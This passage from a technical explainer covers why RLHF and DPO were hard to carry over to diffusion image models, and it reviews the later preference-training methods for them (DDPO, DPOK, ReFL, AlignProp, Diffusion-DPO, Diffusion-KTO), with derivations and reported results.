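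Both studies suggest that a shared score captures most of what current methods can predict about people's preferences. So although differences in taste limit how good a single reward can be, it can still improve pictures for most people.

### Is text any easier to score?

Developers of language models also had to combine conflicting qualities into one number. An answer can be helpful but false, or harmless but useless. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to put truth and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases, but to make an exception for answers that were much more helpful and only slightly worse in other respects. ImageReward's rules have the same structure, with realism in place of truth and faithfulness to the prompt in place of helpfulness. One of the rules mentions "truthfulness", which isn't among ImageReward's criteria and was probably left over from rules for text.

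InstructGPT's reward models for text and the image reward models ImageReward and PickScore all predicted human preferences with between 65% and 71% accuracy. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but if this level of accuracy was enough to improve a language model, it should not have ruled out trying the same with images.

Text is still hard to score. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes a recent move towards finer-grained scoring in text reward models, similar to the attempts to score aspects of image quality separately. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tested judges on written answers from vision-language models, including answers to questions about pictures. The best judges were right 72% of the time, and most did badly on reasoning and safety.

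Some difficulties seem to be greater for images than for text. *Calibrating MLLM as a judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* notes that asking a judge model the same question in several wordings and combining the answers has shown promise for text, but found that the standard versions of this technique did not work well on generated images.

Language models can also adapt to a user's taste more easily after training. Someone who dislikes long answers can ask for short ones, and the model can take that into account from then on. Bai and colleagues note that a diffusion model has no comparable way to interpret a user's history. When they added a written description of each user's tastes to the prompt, GPT-5.5, judging from a profile of the user's past choices, preferred the result to an ordinary Stable Diffusion 3.5 picture 55.7% of the time. Using the personal reward to choose better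 starting noise raised this to 63.0%. The users did not judge the pictures themselves, so they might have seen less of a difference.

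## Why could the language-model algorithms not be run on a diffusion model?

RLHF and DPO both use the likelihood of a complete output. A language model computes this likelihood in one pass of the network, but for a diffusion model it is an integral over every sequence of noisy images that could have led to the picture. Researchers could have estimated this integral with little computation or computed a closely related quantity with much more, so transferring the algorithms was difficult but possible. Training also posed practical difficulties, some of which also arise with language models.

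### Where the algorithms use the likelihood

Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise the average reward of the model's outputs. For a language model, training can't simply differentiate the reward of a sampled answer, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the chosen tokens as they were. The standard solution differentiates the probability of the answer instead:

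$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[r(c,x)\big]=\int r(c,x)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x\mid c)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[r(c,x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big].$$

The last step uses $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$. In practice, the language model generates several answers, the reward model scores them, and the update changes the log-likelihood of each answer in proportion to its score. Developers usually subtract the average score first, so that answers that score below average become less likely. The KL penalty and the DPO loss also depend on the log-likelihoods of complete outputs.

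The log-likelihood of a language model's answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its likelihood is their product, 0.09, and its log-likelihood is about −2.4. Generating the answer takes one pass per token, but once the answer exists, a transformer can compute all three probabilities in a single pass.

### Every path to an image

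A diffusion model reaches an image $x_0$ through a series of noisier images $x_T,\dots,x_1$. Many different series could end in the same picture, and its likelihood counts all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;dx_1\cdots dx_T.$$

Each factor in the product is easy to compute because, with a sampler that adds fresh noise, a denoising step draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on $\mu_\theta$, which the network's prediction determines. The integral is difficult because there are too many paths. If there were 50 steps and each noisy image could take only ten forms, there would be $10^{50}$ paths, and real noisy images vary continuously in thousands of dimensions. Averaging over a random sample of paths doesn't help, because practically every path drawn from the model ends in an image other than the one in question.

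Xu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that image models could not adopt the RLHF method used for language models because it depends on the likelihood of a whole generation, which latent diffusion models don't provide. Researchers still describe the problem this way. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) calls the likelihoods of finished images intractable, and *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes the ratio in the DPO loss as easy to compute for ordinary language models but intractable for diffusion models.

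Diffusion causes the problem, whether the model generates images or text. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes a language model that generates text by diffusion, and its developers could not apply standard DPO to it for the same reason. When an image generator produces a picture token by token, the log-probabilities of the tokens can be added up just as they can for GPT-3.

### A cheap bound and an expensive exact value

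Ho and colleagues' derivation of the denoising loss already contained a substitute for the likelihood. Take the finished image, add noise to it with the usual noising process $q$, and compare how probable the resulting path is under the model and under $q$. The likelihood is the average of that ratio. Because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality),

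$$\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\log\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\right]\approx C-\sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2,$$

where $C$ does not depend on the weights of the network and $w_t$ are the factors that Ho and colleagues dropped. The right-hand side is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Apart from the factors $w_t$, estimating it takes the same routine as a training step, so one network evaluation at a random noise level gives a rough value.

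Using the bound in DPO is a problem because the loss contains differences between log-likelihoods, and the difference between two lower bounds does not bound the true difference. Suppose the bounds for two images are −10 and −12. The true values could be −9.9 and −9, which reverses their order. Estimates from a single noise level are also noisy. Reinforcement-learning methods often exponentiate them to get a ratio of likelihoods, so an error of 1 changes the ratio by a factor of 2.7. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* warns that this can make the updates sensitive to estimation noise.

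An exact value is available from a different sampler. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) showed that every diffusion process has a deterministic counterpart, the probability-flow ODE (ordinary differential equation). It has the same distribution of images at every noise level but follows a fixed path from each starting noise. Since only one path leads to each image, no integral over paths remains. If the image moves along the path with velocity $v$, then

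$$\log p_0(x_0)=\log p_T(x_T)+\int_0^T\nabla\!\cdot v(x_t,t)\,dt.$$

The last term, the integrated divergence, measures how much the flow stretches the space around the path. If a one-dimensional flow doubles all distances on the way from image to noise, the density at the image is twice the density at the noise.

The paper used this to measure Ho and colleagues' model on small images. The exact value was 3.28 bits per number in the image, and the bound was 3.75 (lower is better). Each image has 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 1,400 bits per image. The comparison is imperfect because the bound was calculated from ordinary pixel values and the exact value from pixels with a little noise added. Much of the gap would also probably cancel in DPO, which compares a model with a slightly older copy of itself on the same image.

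Computing the exact likelihood requires running the whole sampler in reverse, from the image to the noise, and estimating the divergence along the way. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) describes this as tractable but warns that training on the likelihood means solving the equation at every optimization step, which can take a prohibitive amount of computation for large models. With 50 solver steps, a DPO pair would need 200 network evaluations (two images, two models, 50 steps) plus the divergence estimates, compared with four evaluations when using the bound and one noise level per image.

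The exact value is also not quite the quantity that the integral over paths defines. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) points out that the likelihood the stochastic model assigns to a given image still cannot be computed, and that the deterministic and stochastic versions of the model can differ when the network's predictions are imperfect.

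Both substitutes for the exact log-likelihood were in print before InstructGPT, so no new mathematics was needed. It was less clear in 2022 whether the denoising loss, which takes less compute, was accurate enough to train on. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) considered it theoretically unjustified to weight the loss by the reward, the simplest way of using it, because the loss isn't an exact log-likelihood. This approach also did worse in their tests than a method that used the exact probability of each denoising step.

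Later evidence is more favorable to the bound. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of estimating it while training a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Estimating the bound at a single random noise level worked about as well as using many. Four of the six estimators gave stable training and strong results. The other two were the only ones that used the weights $w_t$ that the mathematics prescribes. An accurate likelihood may therefore never have been necessary.

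### The work for one image

Black and colleagues generated each training image in 50 denoising steps with guidance, which runs the network twice per step, so each image took 100 network evaluations. They then trained on every step of every image. Training took another 100 evaluations per image, now with backpropagation, because they had found that repeated rounds degraded the pictures unless training also used the guided prediction. Each round used 256 images and so took about 51,000 evaluations.

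A language model also generates step by step. A 300-token answer takes 300 passes, three times as many as the 100-step image. But each pass processes only one new token and reuses stored results for the earlier ones, so together they take roughly as much arithmetic as one pass over the finished answer. Each denoising pass, by contrast, processes the whole image. Training on the answer then takes one more pass, while training on all the denoising steps takes 100.

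By this count, the diffusion model needs about a hundred times as many full passes per output. However, GPT-3 was also much larger, with about 120 times as many parameters as Rombach and colleagues' text-to-image model. This comparison is rough, because the work in a pass also depends on the network's design and the output's size, but it gives no reason to think the total cost was too high for a company that could afford RLHF on GPT-3. Black and colleagues processed 50,000 images, or about 10 million evaluations, in roughly four hours on a cluster of Google's TPU chips.

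Training could also be done with less computation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Flow-GRPO* that 10 steps per image were enough during training for a model that uses 40 steps afterwards. Choi and colleagues got good results after dropping guidance from training, which halves the computation needed for sampling.

### Backpropagating through the sampler

Every denoising step is a smooth function of its input, and so is a reward model such as ImageReward. A developer can therefore use the chain rule to calculate how each weight in the generator affects the score of the finished picture, without needing likelihoods. Language models lack this advantage because each sampled token is a discrete choice.

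The problem is memory, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results, or activations, of every layer that contributed to the output, including those in every denoising step. Suppose one network evaluation produces 2 gigabytes of activations. Fifty guided steps, with two evaluations each, then produce 200 gigabytes for a single image, more than twice the memory of an 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Recomputing activations when they are needed saves memory but takes more time.

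Li and colleagues write that backpropagating through the whole sampling process takes an extremely large amount of memory, and that earlier methods reduced this by training only a small set of added weights or by using only some of the steps. Xu and colleagues kept the activations of one step, picked at random from roughly the last ten of 40 steps. Always using the last step made training very unstable.

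This obstacle applies only to methods that differentiate the reward. When the update uses the probability of each denoising step, as in Black and colleagues' method, a program can process the steps one at a time and discard the activations after each.

### A reward that comes late

A reward model for images scores finished pictures, so if a picture takes 50 denoising steps, the first 49 receive no reward of their own. If the picture turns out badly, the score doesn't show which step went wrong.

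Xu and colleagues tested how early in denoising a score becomes informative. At each of 40 steps, they had the model predict the final picture directly and scored that prediction with ImageReward. Up to step 15, every prediction scored badly. Between steps 15 and 30, some of the better pictures began to stand out. The scores could generally separate good pictures from bad ones only after about step 30, when most of the denoising was over.

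A reward that comes only at the end is a weak explanation for why image models lacked a preference-alignment stage, because InstructGPT had one too. Its reward model gave a single score to each complete answer, and a 300-token answer involves more decisions than a typical sampler has steps. RLHF worked without partial credit, though partial credit may be easier to give for text, since half an answer is readable and a half-denoised image is mostly blur.

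### Samplers without random choices

Reinforcement learning needs different outputs for the same prompt to compare. A language model picks each token at random from a distribution, which provides many choices to reinforce. The fresh noise in Ho and colleagues' sampler also provides random choices. But many faster samplers, and flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3 in normal use, follow a deterministic path, so the same prompt and starting noise always produce the same picture.

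The mathematics of a single step shows the problem. With fresh noise of size $\sigma_t$,

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=-\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant}.$$

Suppose an update moves $\mu_\theta$ by 0.01 in one dimension, and the old model had sampled a value exactly at its mean. If $\sigma_t=0.1$, the new model gives that value 99.5% of its old probability density. If $\sigma_t=0.001$, the ratio is about $2\times10^{-22}$. As the noise goes to zero, even a tiny weight change that shifts the mean makes the old sample impossible under the new model, so training can no longer use the ratio it relies on.

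Liu and colleagues solved this problem for flow-matching models by adding noise during training without changing the distribution of images. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps the deterministic sampler and varies the starting noise instead. Estimates based on the bound also avoid the problem because they need only the finished image.

Training with one sampler and generating with another could lose some of the benefit. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*. They trained a model with the standard amount of noise to score well on ImageReward. Its average score rose from 0.32 to 0.92 with the noisy sampler and to 0.84 with the deterministic one, so about 87% of the improvement carried over.

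Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, using a sampler that adds noise, so deterministic sampling can't explain why the image models of that year lacked a preference stage. Determinism became a more pressing problem later, when developers moved to flow matching.

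## How were diffusion models eventually trained on preferences?

In 2023, researchers worked out four ways to train diffusion models on preferences without calculating the likelihood of a finished image. They weighted the ordinary denoising loss by a reward, treated each denoising step as a choice with a known probability, differentiated the reward through the sampler, and rewrote DPO in terms of denoising errors. In 2025, researchers added a fifth method, for flow-matching models, that compares several images made for the same prompt. All five methods can improve images, but the early experiments were small, and some of the gains disappeared when other groups tested the methods.

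### Weighting pictures by their reward

The simplest method keeps the ordinary training routine but trains the model on its own pictures, giving more weight to the better ones. Lee, Liu and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (February 2023). They built prompts from templates that combined 25 objects with six numbers, nine colours and eight backgrounds. They generated 27,528 pictures, and labellers marked each one good or bad according to whether it matched the prompt.

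| What the prompt specified | Pictures | Good | Bad | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 6,480 | 34.4% | 61.0% | 4.6% |
| Colour | 3,480 | 70.4% | 20.8% | 8.8% |
| Background | 2,400 | 66.9% | 33.1% | 0.0% |
| A combination | 15,168 | 35.8% | 59.9% | 4.3% |

Stable Diffusion had much more trouble with numbers than with colours or backgrounds. The researchers balanced the good and bad labels, so the percentages are better for comparing kinds of prompt than for estimating how often the model fails.

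These labels judge single pictures instead of comparing pairs, so the reward model didn't need the Bradley-Terry formula. A small network took CLIP's vectors for the picture and the prompt and learned to output 1 for good pictures and 0 for bad ones. Lee and colleagues also trained it to pick the real prompt out of a set that included altered versions, such as "green dog" in place of "red dog". The reward model agreed with labellers about 80% of the time when comparing two pictures for a prompt with an unfamiliar object. ImageReward agreed with labellers only 65% of the time on its own test, probably because people agree more easily on whether a picture shows three dogs than on which of two pictures is better overall.

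The generator's loss has two parts. With the denoising error standing in for the log-likelihood, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{own pictures}}\Big[r(c,x_0)\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{web images}}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2\Big].$$

In the first part, a picture with a reward of 0.9 has nine times as much influence as one with a reward of 0.1. The second part is ordinary pretraining on 625,000 attractive web images, weighted by $\lambda$, which keeps the model from overfitting to its own output. FID worsened from 13.97 to 26.59 when Lee and colleagues trained on the labelled pictures alone, but only to 16.76 when they added web images and 16,000 unlabelled pictures. With these additions, the average reward on test prompts rose from 0.43 to 0.79.

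Nine people then compared pictures from the two models for each of 120 prompts. In 50% of comparisons, at least seven of the nine found the trained model's pictures more faithful to the prompt. The paper's headline improvement of up to 47% appears to be this share minus the original model's. The original model did slightly better on image quality, winning 15% of comparisons to the trained model's 10%. The trained model sometimes produced oversaturated colours, duplicated objects or less varied pictures.

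Re-ranking did almost as well. Lee and colleagues generated 16 pictures with the original model and used the reward model to keep the best four. These beat four random pictures on faithfulness by the same majority in 46% of comparisons, with no loss of quality. Compared directly with re-ranking, the trained model won 20% of comparisons on faithfulness and lost 10%, but on quality it won 3% and lost 20%. A developer with a good reward model in early 2023 could therefore reasonably have used it to choose pictures instead of training the generator, provided they had enough computing power.

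The loss also never trains the model to avoid a picture, because the reward is always between 0 and 1. Suppose a model gets 35 pictures out of 100 right, and the reward model gives 0.9 to the right ones and 0.2 to the wrong ones. The wrong pictures then carry 13.0 of the total weight of 44.5, so even ideal training on this loss would leave 29% of the model's pictures wrong.

Xu and colleagues suggest that this limitation explains why reward weighting did badly in their tests. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 separately with several methods, using ImageReward as the reward, and had people compare the results on 466 prompts from real users. The reward-weighted model beat the original 39.5% of the time. RAFT, which trains a model on the highest-scoring of its own pictures, beat the original 49.9% of the time after one round and 21.0% after three. They were promoting a competing method, but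 they also point out that real prompts are more varied and complex than the templates on which reward weighting had succeeded.

### Treating each denoising step as a choice

Black and colleagues avoided the likelihood of the finished picture altogether. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), relies on the fact that every path through the sampler ends in exactly one picture. The average reward over pictures is therefore the same as the average reward over paths, and the probability of a path is easy to compute. It is a product with one factor for each step, so its logarithm is a sum:

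$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x_0)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{paths}}\Big[r(c,x_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big].$$

In reinforcement learning terms, the partly denoised picture is the state, and the next, slightly cleaner picture is the action. Each action comes from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_\theta$, so the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the mean is $(x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta)/\sigma_t^2$.

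Suppose the centre for one number in the picture is 0.50, the noise has size 0.1, and the sampler draws 0.53. The factor is $0.03/0.01=3$. DDPO subtracts the average reward for the prompt, so the update moves the centre up towards 0.53 if the finished picture scored above average, and down if it scored below. This means that DDPO, unlike reward weighting, can make bad pictures less likely. Most of these random draws have little to do with whether the picture turned out well, but their effects tend to cancel out over thousands of pictures.

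DDPO can also make several updates from one batch of pictures by correcting for changes in the model since it generated them. The correction multiplies each step's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This becomes unreliable if the model changes too much, so training stops moving a step's ratio further from 1 once the difference exceeds 0.0001. Black and colleagues note that this limit is very tight by the standards of reinforcement learning.

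*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* tested DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three kinds of reward. The first was the picture's compressed file size, chosen because captions rarely mention it and no prompt can ask for it. The second was the score from the LAION aesthetic predictor. The third was prompt faithfulness, for which the vision-language model LLaVA described each picture and a language model measured how much of the prompt the description covered. Only the aesthetic predictor was trained on people's judgements, so much of the experiment tested the algorithm rather than a preference-alignment stage.

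For the faithfulness test, the prompts paired 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. The original model never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would probably have failed because there were no successes to reinforce. The model improved on this prompt because it was also learning from other animals and activities. It also improved on animals that were not in the training prompts and even on a new activity, taking an exam. A preference stage can therefore help with prompts outside its training data, although all of these prompts were similar.

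DDPO earned higher rewards than reward weighting on both file size and aesthetics, possibly in part because it collected new pictures more often, 256 at a time compared with 10,000 for reward weighting. To check, Black and colleagues let reward weighting collect new pictures more often too. This helped up to a point, but its rewards never matched DDPO's.

They also compared DDPO with using the aesthetic predictor to steer the sampler without training the model. For the prompt "wolf", the average aesthetic score was 5.95 for the original model, 6.14 with steering, and 6.63 after DDPO training on 20,000 scored pictures. Steering took almost two minutes per picture, while the trained model took four seconds.

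Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed a similar algorithm at the same time and came closer to the full RLHF recipe. They used ImageReward as the reward and added a KL penalty. The penalty on finished pictures again requires likelihoods that no one can compute, so they replaced it with an upper bound:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\Big]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right].$$

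The right-hand side compares the two models' paths instead of their pictures. Two models could reach the same pictures by different paths, and then the true penalty would be zero but the bound would be positive. So the bound can overstate how far the model has moved, but can't understate it. The last expression holds because both models add noise of the same size, so only their centres can differ. Computing it only requires running both networks on the same noisy picture.

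In their main experiments, Fan and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four prompts, such as "Four wolves in the park", using 20,000 pictures each time. Eight people compared the results with those of reward-weighted training on the same number of pictures, and preferred DPOK for both faithfulness and quality. Another experiment used the prompt "Four roses", which is also the name of a whiskey. Stable Diffusion tended to draw whiskey because of a quirk in the web captions it had learned from. After training with the ImageReward preference score, it drew flowers, and its average score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

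A general-purpose image model has to handle many prompts at once, and there the gains were smaller:

| Training prompts | ImageReward before | ImageReward after | Aesthetic score before | Aesthetic score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 from COCO | 0.22 | 0.55 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| 183 from DrawBench, a set of test prompts | 0.13 | 0.58 | 5.31 | 5.35 |

The stable aesthetic scores suggest that training did not make the images worse. But ImageReward was both the training reward and the evaluation metric, and the model was tested on the prompts it was trained on, so the table gives no evidence about new prompts or human preferences. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that training on many prompts took longer and needed more tuning and engineering.

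It is unclear how much the KL penalty helped. When Fan and colleagues removed it, their model sometimes drew unnatural shapes and oversaturated colours. But Black and colleagues trained one model on all four DPOK prompts without a penalty, and it scored higher than Fan and colleagues' four separate models. Signs of over-optimization did appear on the wolf prompt within 25,000 pictures, so the penalty may matter more in longer runs.

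The main weakness of both methods is that a single late score must guide every step. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting updates in their survey as highly variable and unstable, especially at large scale. They cite one remedy, proximal reward difference prediction, which trains the model to predict the difference in reward between two pictures. This turns the problem into supervised learning, which is more stable.

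### Differentiating the reward

Xu and colleagues' reward feedback learning (ReFL) uses the gradient of the reward model, which indicates how each pixel would have to change for the score to rise. It runs the sampler to a randomly chosen late step, then predicts the finished picture directly by solving the mixing formula for the clean image:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

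ImageReward scores $\hat x_0$, the final image predicted at a single late denoising step. Backpropagation through that step then adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score. The step has to be late because ImageReward can't reliably score predictions from earlier steps. To limit overfitting, half of each training batch consists of web images and uses the ordinary denoising loss.

On real users' prompts, people preferred ReFL's pictures to the original model's 58.8% of the time. The best alternative, the method of Wu, Sun and colleagues, won 55.2% of comparisons. It labels poor pictures as "weird" during training so that the model learns to associate them with that label. On 90 prompts designed to be difficult, ReFL won 58.5% of comparisons and the alternative won 51.7%.

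ReFL's advantage was modest. On the Bradley-Terry scale, its 58.8% win rate corresponds to a score gap of about 0.36, roughly a fifth of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3. Even this may overstate the advantage, because people ranked the pictures in the same way as the annotators who produced ImageReward's training data, so the test favoured a generator trained to score well on ImageReward.

Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, extended the gradient to the rest of the sampler. They estimated that backpropagating through all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion in the obvious way would take about a terabyte of memory for one image. Their method, AlignProp, reduces the memory needed.

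The first is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction $BA$ to add to it. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix $W$ has a million weights, while a 1,000 × 4 matrix $B$ and a 4 × 1,000 matrix $A$ have 8,000 in total. In AlignProp, LoRA reduced the number of trainable weights from 800 million to 800,000 and halved memory use. The second is gradient checkpointing, which recomputes most intermediate results instead of storing them. It lowered memory use from about 500 gigabytes to 15.

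Once memory was no longer an obstacle, full backpropagation still failed because the model produced the same picture for every prompt within two epochs. Prabhudesai and colleagues prevented this by backpropagating through a random number of the 50 steps in each update. They used HPS v2, a reward model trained on the second Human Preference Dataset, to compare this with fixed numbers of steps. The original model's average score was 2.74. Backpropagating through one step raised it to 2.91, ten steps to 3.14, and a random number of steps to 3.30.

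To see what training had changed, the researchers switched off the LoRA corrections during different parts of sampling. Early corrections mostly affected the picture's content, and later ones mostly affected fine detail. This may explain why training through a single late step, as ReFL does, gives a smaller improvement. The network uses the same weights at every step, so a gradient from a late step also changes what happens in early steps, but only as a side effect.

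People preferred AlignProp's pictures to those of the other models. The figures come from 500 responses to each question:

| AlignProp compared with | Preferred for quality | Preferred for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.2% | 65.6% |
| ReFL | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| DDPO | 82.4% | 63.6% |

AlignProp also trained much faster than DDPO. On the same four GPUs, it reached an HPS v2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. But the original model already scored 2.74, so this comparison covers only a small part of AlignProp's eventual gain.

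Li and colleagues later reported much less favourable results for AlignProp when they compared it and the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 with their own method, Diffusion-KTO. Diffusion-KTO's picture had a higher PickScore than the original model's for 85.2% of prompts and a higher PickScore than AlignProp's for 96.6%, which suggests that AlignProp's pictures were worse than the original's. The corresponding ImageReward figures were 87.2% and 84.4%, which suggests that AlignProp's were slightly better. The results may depend on which reward AlignProp was using, since Prabhudesai and colleagues trained separate models for aesthetics, human preference and other goals. Still, the contrast is a reason to be cautious about gains that researchers measure on their own method.

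One version of DRaFT, another method from 2023, backpropagates through a fixed number of steps. Liu and colleagues report that DRaFT's developers tried several ways to reduce overfitting to the reward and found that scaling down the LoRA correction worked best. Multiplying the correction by 0.5, for example, gives a model partway between the original and the trained one.

LoRA corrections can also be combined. Prabhudesai and colleagues averaged the corrections from a model trained to produce beautiful images and one trained to produce images with small file sizes, and the equal mixture achieved the highest combined reward. This partly solves the problem of weighing one quality against another, because a developer can train for each separately and choose the balance afterwards.

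All these methods need a reward with a useful gradient, which a file size or a whole-number count doesn't have. For file size, Prabhudesai and colleagues had to train a network to approximate it. To train the model to leave books out of its pictures, they used an object detector's confidence that a book was present instead of a yes-or-no answer. DDPO uses only the score, so it doesn't need these workarounds. A gradient also makes it easier to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and Prabhudesai and colleagues name over-optimization as their method's main limitation.

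### DPO with denoising errors

Diffusion-DPO trains on preference pairs directly, so it needs neither a reward model nor new pictures during training. The derivation starts from the DPO loss, which depends on how much training has raised the likelihood of the preferred picture $x_0^w$ relative to the rejected one $x_0^l$. As Liu and colleagues explain, the first change is to replace each finished picture with the whole path that leads to it. The log-probability of a path is a sum over $T$ steps, which equals $T$ times the average over a randomly chosen step. The loss for one pair then has the form

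$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta T\,\mathbb{E}[d_t]\big),\qquad d_t=\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}.$$

This would still require going through every step before applying the function $-\log\sigma$. But that function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its value at an average is never more than the average of its values:

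$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta T\,\mathbb{E}[d_t]\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta T\,d_t)\big].$$

Training can therefore minimize the right-hand side by sampling one random step at a time. The bound may be loose. For example, if $\beta T d_t$ is 3 at one step and −1 at another, the average is 1, so the left-hand side is 0.31, while the right-hand side is 0.68.

The next problem is to find the noisy pictures $x_t$ that the model would have passed through while generating a given finished picture. Sampling them is impractical, so Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to the finished picture, as in pretraining. Because this is an approximation, the resulting loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

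The noising process also supplies a target for each step, namely the distribution $q$ of the slightly cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$ given both $x_t$ and the finished picture. Averaging the log-ratio of the two models over this distribution gives a difference between two KL divergences:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}\right]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

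All three distributions are Gaussian. Apart from a constant that cancels, each divergence is the squared distance between two centres, which is proportional to the squared error in predicting the noise. Write $e=\|\epsilon-\epsilon(x_t,t,c)\|^2$ for that error, with a superscript for the picture and a subscript for the model, and $w_t$ for the factor of proportionality. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T w_t\big[(e_\theta^w-e_{\mathrm{ref}}^w)-(e_\theta^l-e_{\mathrm{ref}}^l)\big]\Big)\right].$$

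The loss falls as the model becomes better than its frozen starting copy at denoising the preferred picture, or worse than that copy at denoising the rejected one. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training lowers the error on the preferred picture from 0.12 to 0.10 and raises the error on the rejected picture from 0.14 to 0.15, and $\beta T w_t$ is 50. The bracket is then $-0.02-0.01=-0.03$, so the argument of $\sigma$ is 1.5 and the loss is 0.20.

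However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. Suppose the error on the preferred picture rises from 0.12 to 0.13 while the error on the rejected picture rises from 0.14 to 0.17. The bracket is now $0.01-0.03=-0.02$, and the loss is 0.31, well below 0.69, even though the model has become worse at denoising both pictures. The loss can therefore improve during training while the model's picture quality declines.

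Li and colleagues' experiments with Diffusion-KTO give some idea of how well Diffusion-DPO works. Diffusion-KTO is a close relative that learns from separate likes and dislikes instead of pairs. Its objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U\!\left(\pm\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}-Q_{\mathrm{ref}}\Big)\right)\right],$$

with a plus sign for liked pictures and a minus sign for disliked ones. The reference level $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is an estimate of how far the model has moved overall. The method takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Li and colleagues tried several shapes for $U$, and the S-shaped function $\sigma$ worked best. It flattens at both ends, so pictures that the model already treats as clearly good or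 clearly bad have little influence on training.

They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the second release of Pick-a-Pic. To turn its pairs into likes and dislikes, they counted a picture as liked if anyone had chosen it, which gave 237,530 liked pictures and 690,538 disliked ones. They used automatic scorers to compare models on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts. The table's last column is a rough estimate of how Diffusion-DPO would have done against the original model, assuming the win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model.

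| Scorer | Diffusion-KTO against original | Diffusion-KTO against Diffusion-DPO | Implied: Diffusion-DPO against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 85.2% | 61.8% | 78% |
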